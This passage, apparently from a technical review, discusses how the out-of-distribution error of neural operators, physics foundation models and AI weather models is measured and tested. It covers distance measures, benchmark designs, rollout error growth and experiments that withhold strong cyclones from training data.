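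The classifier may also rely on differences that barely affect the task. Elyasi and colleagues studied networks that outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound images from six datasets. A classifier could tell which dataset an image came from with a balanced accuracy of 97%. Yet a network trained on the dataset called Unity scored 0.909 on another, HMC-QU, against 0.923 on its own test images. (The score is the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with the correct outline and is 1 for a perfect match.)

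### Three test sets at the same distance

If the training data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a test set might have its mean moved to 0.5, its standard deviation reduced to 0.5, or its standard deviation increased to 1.5. By the formula for normal distributions, all three test sets are at a 2-Wasserstein distance of exactly 0.5 from the training data.

The table gives the other measures, using the accuracy of the best possible classifier instead of a trained one. The last column is the root-mean-square error of y = 1, the straight line that best fits y = x² on these training data.

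| Test set (mean, deviation) | W₂ | Energy distance | MMD², ℓ = 1 | MMD², ℓ = 5 | Best classifier | Points beyond ±2 | Line's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 4.6% | 1.41 |
| Moved (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.140 | 0.047 | 0.0089 | 60% | 7% | 1.75 |
| Narrow (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.061 | 0.0006 | 66% | 0.006% | 0.83 |
| Wide (0, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.034 | 0.0014 | 60% | 18% | 3.42 |

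The wide set is the closest of the three to the training data by energy distance, but it has the most points in regions where training data is sparse, and the line's error on it is 2.4 times the in-distribution error. The narrow set is the easiest for a classifier to distinguish from the training data, but almost none of its points fall in sparse regions, and the line's error on it is lower than the in-distribution error.

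The odd ranking comes from the energy formula. The average gap between a test point and a training point is largest for the wide set, at 1.44, compared with 1.20 for the moved set and 0.89 for the narrow one. But the formula subtracts the average gap between two test points, which is also largest for the wide set. The wide set's energy distance is therefore 2.877 − 1.128 − 1.693 = 0.056. With MMD, the ranking depends on the kernel. The narrow set is the farthest of the three at ℓ = 1, close to the median rule's value, and the nearest at ℓ = 5.

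The share of points beyond ±2 ranks the errors correctly here, but it would not for every model. If the model had smoothed over a sharp peak in the true function at 0, the narrow set would have the largest error.

The Wasserstein, energy and MMD distances are symmetric, so they would stay the same if the wide distribution supplied the training data and the original one the test data. The test points, however, would then lie where training data are plentiful. A symmetric distance therefore cannot account for the large difference Elyasi and colleagues found between two networks that each scored about 0.93 on their own data. The network trained on the CAMUS dataset scored 0.514 on EchoNet-Dynamic, while the one trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.789 on CAMUS.

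An asymmetric formula may not solve the problem. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of test density to training density over the test points, so it usually changes when the two datasets swap roles. Yet it is 0.32 for the narrow set and 0.22 for the wide one, so it still puts the two sets in the wrong order when compared with the line's errors. The average distance from test points to their nearest training examples works better because only test points in regions with few training examples raise it much.

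### Which differences matter to the model?

A distance over all the inputs also doesn't reflect which of them affect the answer. Adcock and colleagues point out that widening each of d parameter ranges by δ gives a Wasserstein distance that grows as δ√d. By this measure, widening 100 parameter ranges by 10% each is the same shift as doubling the range of one parameter. A model could easily stay accurate under one of these shifts and fail under the other.

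Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, show exactly how relevance enters for one type of neural operator. It solves the Poisson problem, which includes finding a steady temperature from a pattern of heat sources. As with the rod, the pattern splits into waves. The correct solution multiplies the strength fᵢ of each wave by 1/λᵢ, where λᵢ is larger for finer waves. A model that multiplies by h(λᵢ) instead has

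error² = Σ λᵢ (1/λᵢ − h(λᵢ))² fᵢ²,

where the error compares the slopes of the two temperature fields. If the model is exact for a coarse wave, strengthening that wave moves the input away from the training data without adding any error. Strengthening a wave that the model handles badly by the same amount can add a great deal. In four experiments, weighting the model's mistakes by the waves in each test input consistently predicted its error, while averages over all waves could mislead. The method depends on knowing the right multiplier for every wave, which is rarely possible outside problems like this one.

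When researchers don't know which inputs matter, they often measure distance in a lower-dimensional representation of the data. Morais, Alikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Wireless Dataset Similarity*, divided simulated radio data from a university campus into 20 areas. For each area, they trained a network to compress the radio measurements and tested it on the other areas. They then checked how well 16 distances tracked the loss in performance. The table gives the correlations for five of these distances, calculated on the raw data, on a version that UMAP reduced to two numbers per measurement, and on a version that a compression network trained on all the areas reduced to 32.

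| Distance | Raw data | UMAP | Compression network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Energy | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Wasserstein | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Between the two averages | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMD with the usual kernel | −0.06 | 0.04 | −0.02 |

The choice of description mattered at least as much as the choice of distance. Even the distance between the two averages, which ignores spread, did very well with the right description. MMD probably failed because of its kernel, since energy distance, which is an MMD with a different kernel, did much better on the raw data. The ranking also changed with the task. When the network had to choose the best direction for a radio beam, the correlation for Wasserstein distance on the raw data fell to 0.23, while the correlation for proxy A-distance stayed at 0.61.

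The heart-ultrasound comparison supports the same conclusion. Of the five distances that Elyasi and colleagues tested, MMD was generally the best on hand-designed image features, but a measure based on averages and higher moments did best after they normalised the images. Wasserstein distance did best on the outlining network's features, where its correlation with performance was −0.94. But there were only 15 pairs of datasets, all from the same six, and the correlation on the network's features weakened substantially without the CAMUS dataset.

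In a larger test from immunology, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *CaliPPer*, studied ten models that predict whether immune receptors bind to a target. Their distance measure combines the separate protein chains of the receptor and the target, and gives more weight to the chains on which an unusual sequence is most informative. Its absolute correlation with performance ranged from 0.80 to 0.92 across the ten models. For the five models of T-cell receptors, the average was 0.87, compared with 0.43 for a simpler measure, the mean number of letter changes in one receptor chain. Zheng and colleagues credit the weighting of the chains. However, the simpler measure also averaged over all training sequences instead of using the nearest one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weighting from the effect of using the nearest sequence.

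### From one kind of shift to another

A distance can track error well on one kind of shift and fail on another. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, 2021) used artificial corruptions such as blur to fit straight lines that predict the drop in an image classifier's accuracy from various distances. One of these was the Fréchet distance, which applies the Wasserstein formula for normal distributions to a network's features. Its predictions were off by an average of 3.9 percentage points on other artificial corruptions.

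Accuracy was much harder to predict under natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs and sketches. The best predictor was the fall in the classifier's confidence, which was off by 5.0 points. Using the classifier's average confidence as the accuracy estimate was off by 9.2 points. The Fréchet distance did worse than that, and MMD was off by about 10 points. Distances based on how easily the datasets can be told apart were not significantly better than assuming no drop in accuracy, which was off by 23 points.

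The problem persists in newer methods. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of predicting a model's accuracy without test labels on 29 shifted datasets, and none worked on every dataset. One method computes a Wasserstein distance between the labels a model predicts on the test data and the true labels of ordinary validation data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.98 with their true ranking. Another test used models trained on data where most blond people were women. On photographs of blond men, the method ranked these models in nearly reverse order, with a correlation of −0.92.

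A distance designed to compare training and test data may carry over better from one task to another. *TabMF* (2026) measures distance in a learned representation of whole tables of data. These distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 with published accuracy drops on nine tasks. The best alternative reached 0.85, but nine tasks are too few to show that TabMF is better.

The choice of distance measure can also change the shape of a degradation curve, even when the models and images stay the same. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from photographs of other things. For each pair, they measured how differently ten image classifiers represent the pasted object and the object it replaced. As this distance grew, all 35 models they tested lost accuracy steadily, by 9 to 19 percentage points in total. Using classifiers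 to measure the distance might have made the result circular, but accuracy also declined with distances from separately trained image features. Distances based on text descriptions or on WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, produced curves of a different shape.

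## How are tests built that change a simulation's initial and boundary conditions?

Testers can choose the shift in a simulation instead of measuring it afterwards. Published tests differ mainly in what they change, such as the smoothness of an input function, the values at the boundary, the time between frames or the length of the forecast.

### Making the input rougher or smoother

Many testers draw input functions from a Gaussian random field, a probability distribution over curves in which the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The correlation length l controls how smooth the curves are. In the most common version, the values at two points a distance r apart have correlation exp(−r²/(2l²)). On an interval of length 1, a curve with l = 0.1 crosses zero about three times on average, while fewer than a third of curves with l = 1 cross zero at all.

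Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a systematic test from this recipe in *Reliable extrapolation of deep neural operators informed by physics or sparse observations*. They trained DeepONets on two problems. In the first, the network receives a curve v(x) and predicts its integral from 0 to x. The second is a diffusion-reaction equation, ∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x² + ku² + v(x), which describes a substance that spreads along a line, reacts with itself, and enters at a rate v(x) that varies with position. The random curve v(x) is a source here rather than an initial condition, but the procedure would be the same for a rod's starting temperature.

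They trained networks at ten correlation lengths from 0.1 to 1.0, using 1,000 curves for each, and tested every network at all ten. Of the 100 pairs of training and test lengths, ten match, 45 have test curves rougher than the training curves, and 45 have smoother ones. The relative L2 error was below 1% when the lengths matched, and it stayed small on smoother curves. On rougher curves, it grew with the size of the shift.

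Zhu and colleagues measured the shift as the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two random fields. For rougher test curves, the error was proportional to the distance raised to the power 1.7 for the integral, 2.1 for the diffusion-reaction equation with k = 0.01, and 1.9 for the same equation with k = 0.5. Doubling the distance therefore multiplies the error by about 3.2 for the integral and 4.3 for the diffusion-reaction equation with k = 0.01.

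This rule can't hold indefinitely, because the distance has an upper limit. All the curves have variance 1 at every point of an interval of length 1, so the two variance terms in the formula for W₂² add up to 2, and the remaining term can only reduce the total. The distance from the training curves therefore never exceeds √2, or about 1.41, however rough the test curves become, so a distance of 0.5 can double only once. Very rough inputs also bunch together near the right-hand end of the axis, where a small step in distance can cover a large change in roughness.

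The exponent also changed with the coefficient k. Its 95% confidence interval was 2.01 to 2.25 for the smaller k and 1.79 to 1.92 for the larger k, so the error grew more slowly when the equation was more strongly nonlinear. Zhu and colleagues call this surprising and preliminary. If changing one coefficient can change the exponent, an exponent measured on one equation may not hold for another.

Error in this test depends as much on the direction of the shift as on its distance. Because the Wasserstein distance is symmetric, the 45 rougher pairs and the 45 smoother pairs have the same set of distances, but their errors are very different. Plotted together, the pairs would form two branches, and the power laws describe only the upper one. The likely reason for the difference in error is that rough random curves contain both slow and fast waves, while smooth curves contain almost no fast ones.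 Training on rough curves therefore covers the waves found in smooth curves, but not vice versa.

The best network width also depended on whether the test curves were rougher than the training curves. With only 100 training curves, the in-distribution error and the error on rougher curves both fell and then rose as the network became wider, but the error on rougher curves began to rise at a smaller width. Choosing the width by in-distribution error would therefore give a network too wide for rougher curves.

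An earlier study, *Operator learning for predicting multiscale bubble growth dynamics* (2020), trained a DeepONet on pressure curves with a single length, l = 0.2. It tested the model on lengths from 0.07 to 0.9 and found the highest errors at small lengths. *Two-Step MV-DeepONet* (2026) also trains on a single length, l = 0.25, but for the Darcy equation, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material. The inputs are permeability fields, which give how easily fluid passes through the material at each point. Across the shifted lengths, the mean error was 70% for one DeepONet variant and 3.6% for another, which stayed below 10% at every length except 0.105.

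A gap that wide would probably appear with any reasonable choice of test lengths. But the averages depend on that choice, since adding a few more lengths near 0.1 would raise the 3.6%. For someone who knows how rough their inputs will be, the error at each length is more useful than the average.

### Moving the boundary values

In *One Operator to Rule Them All?*, Lennon Shikhman tests what happens when only the boundary values change. The problem is again the Poisson equation, which here describes the steady temperature of a square plate with internal heat sources. The boundary data specify the temperature along the left and bottom edges and the heat flow through the other two. A Fourier neural operator predicts the temperature across the plate from the heat sources and boundary data.

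Shikhman trained two models, each on a different family of boundary data, and a third that received no boundary data. The table gives their relative L2 errors.

| Model | Tested on original boundaries | Tested on shifted boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original boundaries | 0.078 | 0.489 |
| Trained on shifted boundaries | 0.601 | 0.102 |
| Trained on original, no boundary data in the input | 0.999 | 1.001 |

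Each model's error on the other family was about six times its in-distribution error. The second model's score of 0.102 shows that the same design can learn the shifted boundaries. In the last row, a control, the model had no boundary data and did no better than predicting zero everywhere, so the boundary values clearly matter to the answer.

The comparison does not isolate one cause, because the shifted family raises the average edge temperature by 0.6 and the average heat flow by 0.2, and also makes the variations in heat flow 60% larger. Shikhman therefore also varied two properties separately. Moving the average edge temperature through seven levels from −1 to +1 raised the error smoothly, and by similar amounts in both directions. Adding finer waves to the edge temperatures, by raising the limit from 6 waves in training to 8, 10 and 12 in the test, increased the error at every step.

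The first sweep needs care because the shift also changes the denominator of the relative error. If the fixed edge temperatures all rise by δ and the heat flows stay the same, the exact solution rises by δ everywhere, so the same absolute error becomes a smaller share of a larger correct answer. Suppose a solution averages zero with a root-mean-square size of 0.5, and a model is perfect except that it ignores the shift.

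| Shift δ | Size of true solution | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 71% |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 89% |

Between the last two rows the absolute error doubles, but the relative error rises by only a quarter, much as it tapered off for the line and the parabola. Plotting the absolute error as well would show the doubling, as would dividing every error by one fixed number, such as the typical size of an in-distribution solution. The changing denominator may also partly explain why the error in the reverse direction, 0.601, is higher than 0.489. Solutions with the original boundaries are probably smaller, so the same absolute error gives a larger relative error.

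Another weakness is that Shikhman trained each model only once, with a single random seed. The seed fixes the model's random starting weights and the order of its training examples, so a different seed gives a somewhat different model. The published spreads, such as 0.489 ± 0.022, describe how much the error varied between batches of test problems, not how much it would vary between training runs. The choice of seed is unlikely to explain a sixfold rise in both directions, but the exact shape of the sweeps is less certain.

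A more serious problem is that the reference answers were far from the true solution, unless the solver began from a very good guess. Shikhman computed them with the Jacobi method, which repeatedly replaces each grid value with the average of its four neighbours plus a contribution from the local source. Shikhman ran 220 rounds for the training answers and 320 for the test answers. On a 64 × 64 grid with these boundary conditions, the standard estimate is that each round removes about 0.03% of the smoothest part of the solver's error, so 93% of it remains after 220 rounds and 90% after 320. In 220 rounds, the influence of an edge spreads inwards by roughly ten grid cells.

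The broad result probably holds, because the models had a definite calculation to learn even though the solver had not converged, and they failed to reproduce it when the boundaries changed. But the figures could be quite different with a converged solver, because the boundary values would then affect the whole square instead of mainly a strip along its edges.

Shikhman's wider study, *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, deals with the seed problem by training 50 models for each combination of three designs and five equations, 750 in all. One test changes the end condition of the Black–Scholes equation, which prices financial options. The calculation runs backwards from the option's payoff on its final day, so the payoff serves as an initial condition. On unfamiliar kinds of payoff, the convolutional neural operator design failed severely. DeepONet had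 the highest in-distribution error of the three designs but degraded least on these payoffs.

The study summarises each test by a degradation ratio, which is the worst error over all the shifted settings divided by the model's in-distribution error. This is reasonable for someone worried about the worst case. However, adding settings can raise the worst error but never lower it, so two ratios are comparable only if they cover the same settings.

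### Stepping outside a stated range

Engineers often describe a model's training data by the range of each parameter, so the natural test is to use values outside those ranges. Li, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems*, did this for the advection equation, which describes a substance carried along by a flow. The boundary values lay between −10 and 10 in training, and either between −15 and −10 or between 10 and 15 in the shifted test. The flow velocities in the test were also outside the training range, either weaker or stronger overall.

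The score was the squared error divided by the variance of the true solution. It rose from 0.080 to 0.083 for the model that the study proposes, and from 0.228 to 0.345 for a transformer that receives ten earlier frames. The proposed model looks stable, but this may again be an effect of dividing by the variance. The average square of the boundary values is 33 in training and 158 in the shifted test, which is 4.75 times as large. If the variance of the solution grew in the same proportion, a constant score would mean that the typical error had more than doubled.

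The velocities changed at the same time, so the test also can't show how much of the rise came from the boundaries. It pools shifts in both directions into one score, so a model that failed only on high boundary values would look moderately worse overall. A curve would need separate scores for each direction at more than one distance.

*Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (Frieden, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) tested models at several distances beyond their training ranges. These robots have a flexible backbone that bends when tendons pull on it. The models predict the robot's shape from its length, thickness, material stiffness, tendon layout and tendon tensions. The shifted tests used parameters up to 20% above the top of their training ranges, in four bins 5 percentage points wide. Each bin had 1,000 designs, and each parameter in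 a design exceeded its training maximum by its own random percentage from within the bin. The results are averages over three seeds.

The nearest bin was easier than the ordinary test, although one would expect it to be slightly harder. In some cases the relative error fell from about 10% to 3%. Frieden and colleagues explain that larger parameter values can make the backbone stiffer, so it moves less and its shape is easier to predict.

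This effect is strong because every shifted design has all its parameters above the training maximum, while ordinary test designs are scattered throughout the training ranges. The bending stiffness of a round rod is proportional to the stiffness of its material times the fourth power of its radius, so a backbone with both at the top of their training ranges is 7.6 times as stiff as one with both in the middle. The first step outside the training data is therefore also a jump from typical robots to unusually stiff ones. The tendon tensions may matter too. In the nearest bin, all four are between 5 and 5.25 newtons, so their pulls would largely cancel out if the tendons are spaced evenly around the backbone.

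A better starting point for the curve would be designs with every parameter just below its maximum. Comparing those with designs just above the maximums would show the effect of leaving the range. Testing below each minimum would also help, where the backbones are thinner and softer and the models would probably do much worse.

Beyond the first bin, the errors rose and the models' accuracy ranking changed. Frieden and colleagues tested two DeepONets and two Fourier neural operators. One of each predicted the backbone's position and orientation, and the others predicted the positions of the tendons. The DeepONet that predicted orientation was the most accurate of the four in-distribution but the least accurate at the largest shifts. The other DeepONet's error levelled off, which made it the most accurate at those shifts. If Frieden and colleagues had tested only the nearest bin, they would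 have seen an improvement and missed both the later decline in accuracy and the change in ranking.

### Two axes at once

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PhysBiasBench, a benchmark that changes two properties of a simulation together. It tests five designs of physics foundation model, which are large networks meant for reuse across many equations. The tests use eight equations on a two-dimensional grid, including ones for waves, fluid flow and chemical reactions.

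The benchmark varies the complexity of the initial condition across five levels. For the wave equation, complexity is the number of bumps in the starting surface, from one to five. For most of the other equations, it is the number of wave frequencies that make up the starting field. The benchmark also varies the time between frames by simulating 100 frames and keeping every frame, every second frame, and so on up to every fifth. With wider spacing, the equation and starting field stay the same, but the model has to predict larger changes at each step.

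Three of the 25 cells supply the training data. The table shows what is unfamiliar in each of the others.

| Complexity of start | Every frame | Every 2nd | Every 3rd | Every 4th | Every 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | complexity | complexity | complexity | both |
| 2 | time step | *trained* | combination | combination | time step |
| 3 | time step | combination | *trained* | combination | time step |
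| 4 | time step | combination | combination | *trained* | time step |
| 5 | both | complexity | complexity | complexity | both |

In the training data, complicated initial conditions always occur with long time steps, much as heavy loads occur with thick beams in the earlier example. The six cells marked "combination" test whether the models can separate the effects of the two.

Chu and colleagues measure the loss in each cell with a degradation ratio called ShiftDamage:

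ShiftDamage = error in the cell ÷ mean error in the three trained cells.

Both errors are averaged over ten predicted frames for the same model and equation. If a model's error is 4% on the trained cells and 10% in another cell, its ShiftDamage there is 2.5. A value below 1 means the model did better in that cell than on the trained cells.

Changing the time step did more harm than changing the initial condition. The median ShiftDamage was 1.9 for unfamiliar time steps, 1.3 for unfamiliar initial-condition complexity and 1.6 for both together. The mean was 4.8 both for unfamiliar time steps and for the two changes together, much higher than the medians, because some pairs of model and equation failed badly. On the wave equation, ShiftDamage was around 9 for most cells with an unfamiliar time step. With balanced training data, unseen combinations of familiar time steps and complexity levels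 had a mean of 2.6, about the same as unfamiliar complexity, so staying within both training ranges gave no protection on average.

When the benchmark keeps every frame, the time steps are short and the wave's surface changes less between frames than it ever did in training. A forecast of no change would therefore be more accurate, yet the models' errors were about as far above baseline as with the longest steps. The models had probably learned to move the wave by roughly the same amounts as in training, and so moved it too far.

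When both changed, the median ShiftDamage was 1.6. That is lower than the 1.9 for the time step alone, and lower than the roughly 2.5 (1.9 × 1.3) that might be expected if the two shifts had independent effects that multiplied. Medians over many models and equations don't have to multiply, but the result suggests that single-factor results predict the combined one poorly. Relative errors also tend to level off once a forecast is badly wrong, so a second shift can add less damage.

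The error fell below the baseline in some cells for the Gray–Scott equations (which describe two reacting chemicals), Kolmogorov flow (a fluid stirred by a regular force), and the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Most of these cells had simpler initial conditions. As with the stiff robots, a simpler start can reduce the prediction error by more than its unfamiliarity increases it.

The benchmark's construction suggests another explanation for two of the three. For Kolmogorov flow, the "initial condition" axis changes the pattern of the stirring force, from 2 waves to 6, and the benchmark discards the first 500 of 600 simulated frames. For Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, it discards the first 100 of 200, which gives a chaotic system time to lose some traces of its initial state. Levels 1 and 5 may then look more alike than their labels suggest. For these two equations, a ShiftDamage near 1 is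 weak evidence that models can handle new initial conditions.

ShiftDamage also doesn't measure how accurate a model was on the cells it trained on. The Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a spreading population, was one of the equations most sensitive to the time step, but it had the lowest median error on the trained cells, 1.1%. A fivefold rise from there still leaves an error of only 5.5%. One version of a model called MORPH had an error of 133% on the wave equation in the cells it had trained on. A ShiftDamage of 1 for that model would mean that its predictions were just as bad in the other cells.

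### Forecasting past the training horizon

Testers can create a shift without new initial or boundary conditions by lengthening the forecast. They run a rollout for more steps than the model made in training and plot the error at each step. In PhysBiasBench, the models receive five frames and learn to predict the next ten, and the test continues for another five.

Across 160 pairs of model and equation, Chu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between the error on the first predicted frame and the average error over ten frames. But the first-frame error had a correlation of only 0.04 with amplification, which is the ten-frame error divided by the first-frame error, so it is almost useless for predicting how fast a model's errors will grow.

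These two results are consistent because the ten-frame error is the first-frame error multiplied by the amplification. First-frame errors ranged from 0.2% to 37%, while amplification ranged from 0.9 to 31.5. Across such a varied collection, the first-frame error largely determines which forecasts are good. But if two models have first-frame errors of 5% and 6%, amplification can easily outweigh that difference.

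Both correlations are for forecasts within the training horizon. The differences can be much larger beyond it, as in this comparison of each design's medium-sized pretrained version on the wave equation. The initial conditions and time steps are the same as in training.

| Design | Error at frame 1 | Error at frame 15 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOT | 2.0% | 10% | 5.3× |
| GPhyT | 4.7% | 18% | 3.9× |
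| MORPH | 6.0% | 456% | 76× |
| Poseidon | 10.0% | 59% | 5.9× |
| MPP | 14% | 123% | 8.6× |

For this equation, MORPH predicts the first frame more accurately than Poseidon, but its error on the fifteenth is nearly eight times Poseidon's. A test that stopped after one frame would rank MORPH higher, even though Poseidon is better for long forecasts.

*Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* gives a bound that shows how this can happen. Suppose that one step of the model is off by at most ε, and that the learned step can stretch the gap between two states by a factor of at most L. The error after the next step is then at most L times the present error, plus ε for the new mistake. Starting from zero error, after m steps it is at most

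ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(m−1)).

With ε = 1, the bound after ten steps is 4.5 if L = 0.8, 10 if L = 1, and 26 if L = 1.2. After fifteen steps, the bounds are 4.8, 15 and 72. A one-step test estimates ε but not L, so two models with the same one-step error can have very different bounds. Measuring ε properly is also hard, because it must hold on every state the rollout reaches. Those states include the model's own inaccurate predictions, which an ordinary one-step test leaves out.

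The same study's experiments are consistent with this. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the Fourier neural operator had the lowest one-step error but degraded the most over rollouts, while DeepONet showed the opposite pattern. On fluid flow, all three designs performed well when the viscosity changed but deteriorated substantially over long rollouts.

In a chaotic system, some of that growth is unavoidable, because two nearly identical states drift apart even when the solver is exact. To estimate how much, a tester can run the solver from two starting states that differ by about the model's first-step error and measure how quickly they separate.

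### Rules for designing the test

The first rule is to vary one factor at a time before combining several. In their main experiments, Li, Sun and Wang varied the equation's parameters with the boundaries fixed, then the boundaries with the parameters fixed, and then both. This approach also requires far fewer runs. With four factors at five levels each, changing one factor at a time takes 17 settings, while a full grid takes 625. The tester can use the time saved to test the combinations most likely to occur in use. Some combinations still need testing because the PhysBiasBench models often failed on unseen pairs of familiar levels.

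Tests should vary each factor in both directions from the training data and keep the two sets of results separate. Rougher and smoother inputs gave completely different curves for DeepONet, and an average would have described neither. If the training data fill a range, the test should also include settings just inside each end. Otherwise readers may confuse the effect of leaving the range with the effect of moving to an unusual part of it.

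Two levels are not enough to show the shape of a curve. If the error is 2% at a distance of 0.2 and 8% at 0.4, a straight line through these points predicts 20% at 0.8, but a power law with exponent 2 predicts 32%. A third level would distinguish them, and a few more would show whether the error flattens or falls anywhere.

Testers should also train each model several times and report the variation between training runs separately from the variation between test problems. If results from single runs have a standard deviation of s, the average of three runs has a standard error of 0.58s, compared with 0.32s for ten runs and 0.14s for fifty. Three runs may be enough to show a sixfold rise in error, but not to rank two models whose error curves are close together.

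The reference solver needs checking at every level of shift, because shifts that are hard for a model are often hard for the solver too. Zhu and colleagues solved the diffusion-reaction equation on a grid of 101 points, which gives 50 grid steps per correlation length when l = 0.5 but only 10 when l = 0.1. The error of a solver like theirs grows roughly as the square of the grid spacing relative to l, so it would be about 25 times larger for the rougher curves at l = 0.1. That error was probably still well below the model's, but it might not be for much rougher inputs.

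Solver error can be checked by re-solving a few problems at each level with half the grid spacing and, for an iterative method like Jacobi's, many more iterations. If the answers change by an amount comparable to the model's error, the curve partly reflects the solver's error.

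## How are weather and climate models tested on conditions they never saw?

Testers can't restart the real atmosphere from a chosen state, as they can a simulated rod. The weather has only one history, and most AI weather models learn it from the same dataset, ERA5. ERA5 is a reanalysis, which means that a physics-based model combined past observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere at regular intervals. A network learns to predict the next state, usually six or twelve hours later, and makes longer forecasts by rollout, feeding each prediction back in as input.

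Researchers can test a weather or climate model on unfamiliar conditions by removing a type of event from its training data, choosing real events outside the range of that data, or using a hypothetical future climate. The hypothetical climate is the only case with no observations to compare with the model's output.

### Withholding the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a model called FourCastNet on weather data without strong tropical cyclones (also called hurricanes or typhoons). They measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, where lower pressure means a stronger storm. From the data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every global snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which corresponds roughly to storms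 of Category 3 and above on a scale of 1 to 5.

The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. For the restricted model, these were gray swans, events that are physically possible but absent from the record.

Removing the strong cyclones cut the number of snapshots by a quarter, so the smaller training set alone could have made forecasts worse. Sun and colleagues therefore made a control set of the same reduced size that kept all the strong cyclones. They also made two sets that left out strong cyclones in a single ocean basin, and trained five networks on each set.

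| Training set | What it leaves out | Forecasts of the test storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | nothing | fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | a random quarter, but no strong cyclones | about as good as Full |
| No strong cyclones | strong cyclones everywhere | stall near 980 hPa |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | those in the Western Pacific | partly successful in that basin |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | those in the North Atlantic | partly successful in that basin |

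In forecasts started a day before the storm's pressure fell to 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storm would strengthen for about a day and then almost stop strengthening, with its pressure barely falling below 980 hPa. In forecasts started a day after that point, they predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for five days, while almost all the forecasts from the Full and Random networks fell below 970 hPa. An emergency planner relying on the networks trained without strong cyclones would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

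The restricted networks did about as well as the others on global weather, cyclone paths, and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms. Average accuracy therefore would not have shown which networks could forecast a Category 5 storm.

The restricted networks' training data still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, so a global range check on pressure would have classed the test storms as familiar. Those training storms didn't help the networks with tropical cyclones, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released as water vapour condenses, while storms at higher latitudes get it from contrasts between warm and cold air. The relationship between wind and pressure also differs between them.

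Training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones predicted that every test storm there would intensify, with pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. On three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as the Full networks. Networks trained without strong Atlantic cyclones also did much better in the Atlantic than those trained without any strong cyclones, but this was an easier test because they were still trained on most of the world's strong cyclones. Atlantic storms accounted for only about 9% of the data removed globally, compared with 51% for the Western Pacific.

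Sun and colleagues also checked whether the restricted networks failed because they had not learned a basic physical balance. Around a cyclone, the inward push of the pressure difference should balance the outward forces on the rotating air. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the restricted and Full networks broke this balance about equally badly, so enforcing it might do little to improve forecasts of unseen storms.

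### What the removal itself teaches

Part of the stall near 980 hPa may come from how the experiment removes storms. FourCastNet's training uses the next two time steps as targets, so Sun and colleagues also had to remove the two snapshots before each strong one. A 990 hPa storm therefore remains in the training data only if it stayed above 988 hPa for the next 12 hours. Storms that kept strengthening are missing, and a network that fits the remaining data well will learn that storms stop strengthening there.

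Near the cut-off, the removal therefore changes which output follows a given input, so this is not a pure covariate shift. Any experiment that withholds extreme outcomes from a forecasting model has the same problem, because the run-up to each extreme must also be withheld. This problem is unlikely to explain the whole failure, because the networks also predicted weakening for storms that started well past the cut-off, where they had no training examples.

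The experiment covers one model and one hazard, and its storm categories apply only within ERA5. More Category 5 storms actually occurred in those six years than the 20 in the test, since the average is five to seven a year. The experiment also gives only two points rather than a degradation curve, because it uses a single global cut-off. Each further cut-off would need five more networks, each taking seven days on four graphics processors, for a total of 140 processor-days.

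### Generating a storm is easier than forecasting one

The storm generator StormGen seems to have succeeded where FourCastNet failed. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained it on hourly rainfall over southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024, as they report in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*. StormGen takes the first hours of a storm and a description of the desired storm, and produces rainfall maps for the following hours. It is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into something resembling its training data, so each run gives a different storm.

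Tsao and colleagues withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017. They then generated 32 versions of each, many of which fell in the same extreme range. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak. For a storm that lasted 40 hours and peaked at 50 mm an hour, that means 32 to 50 hours and 40 to 62.5 mm an hour. The share varied between storms but didn't fall steadily as severity increased.

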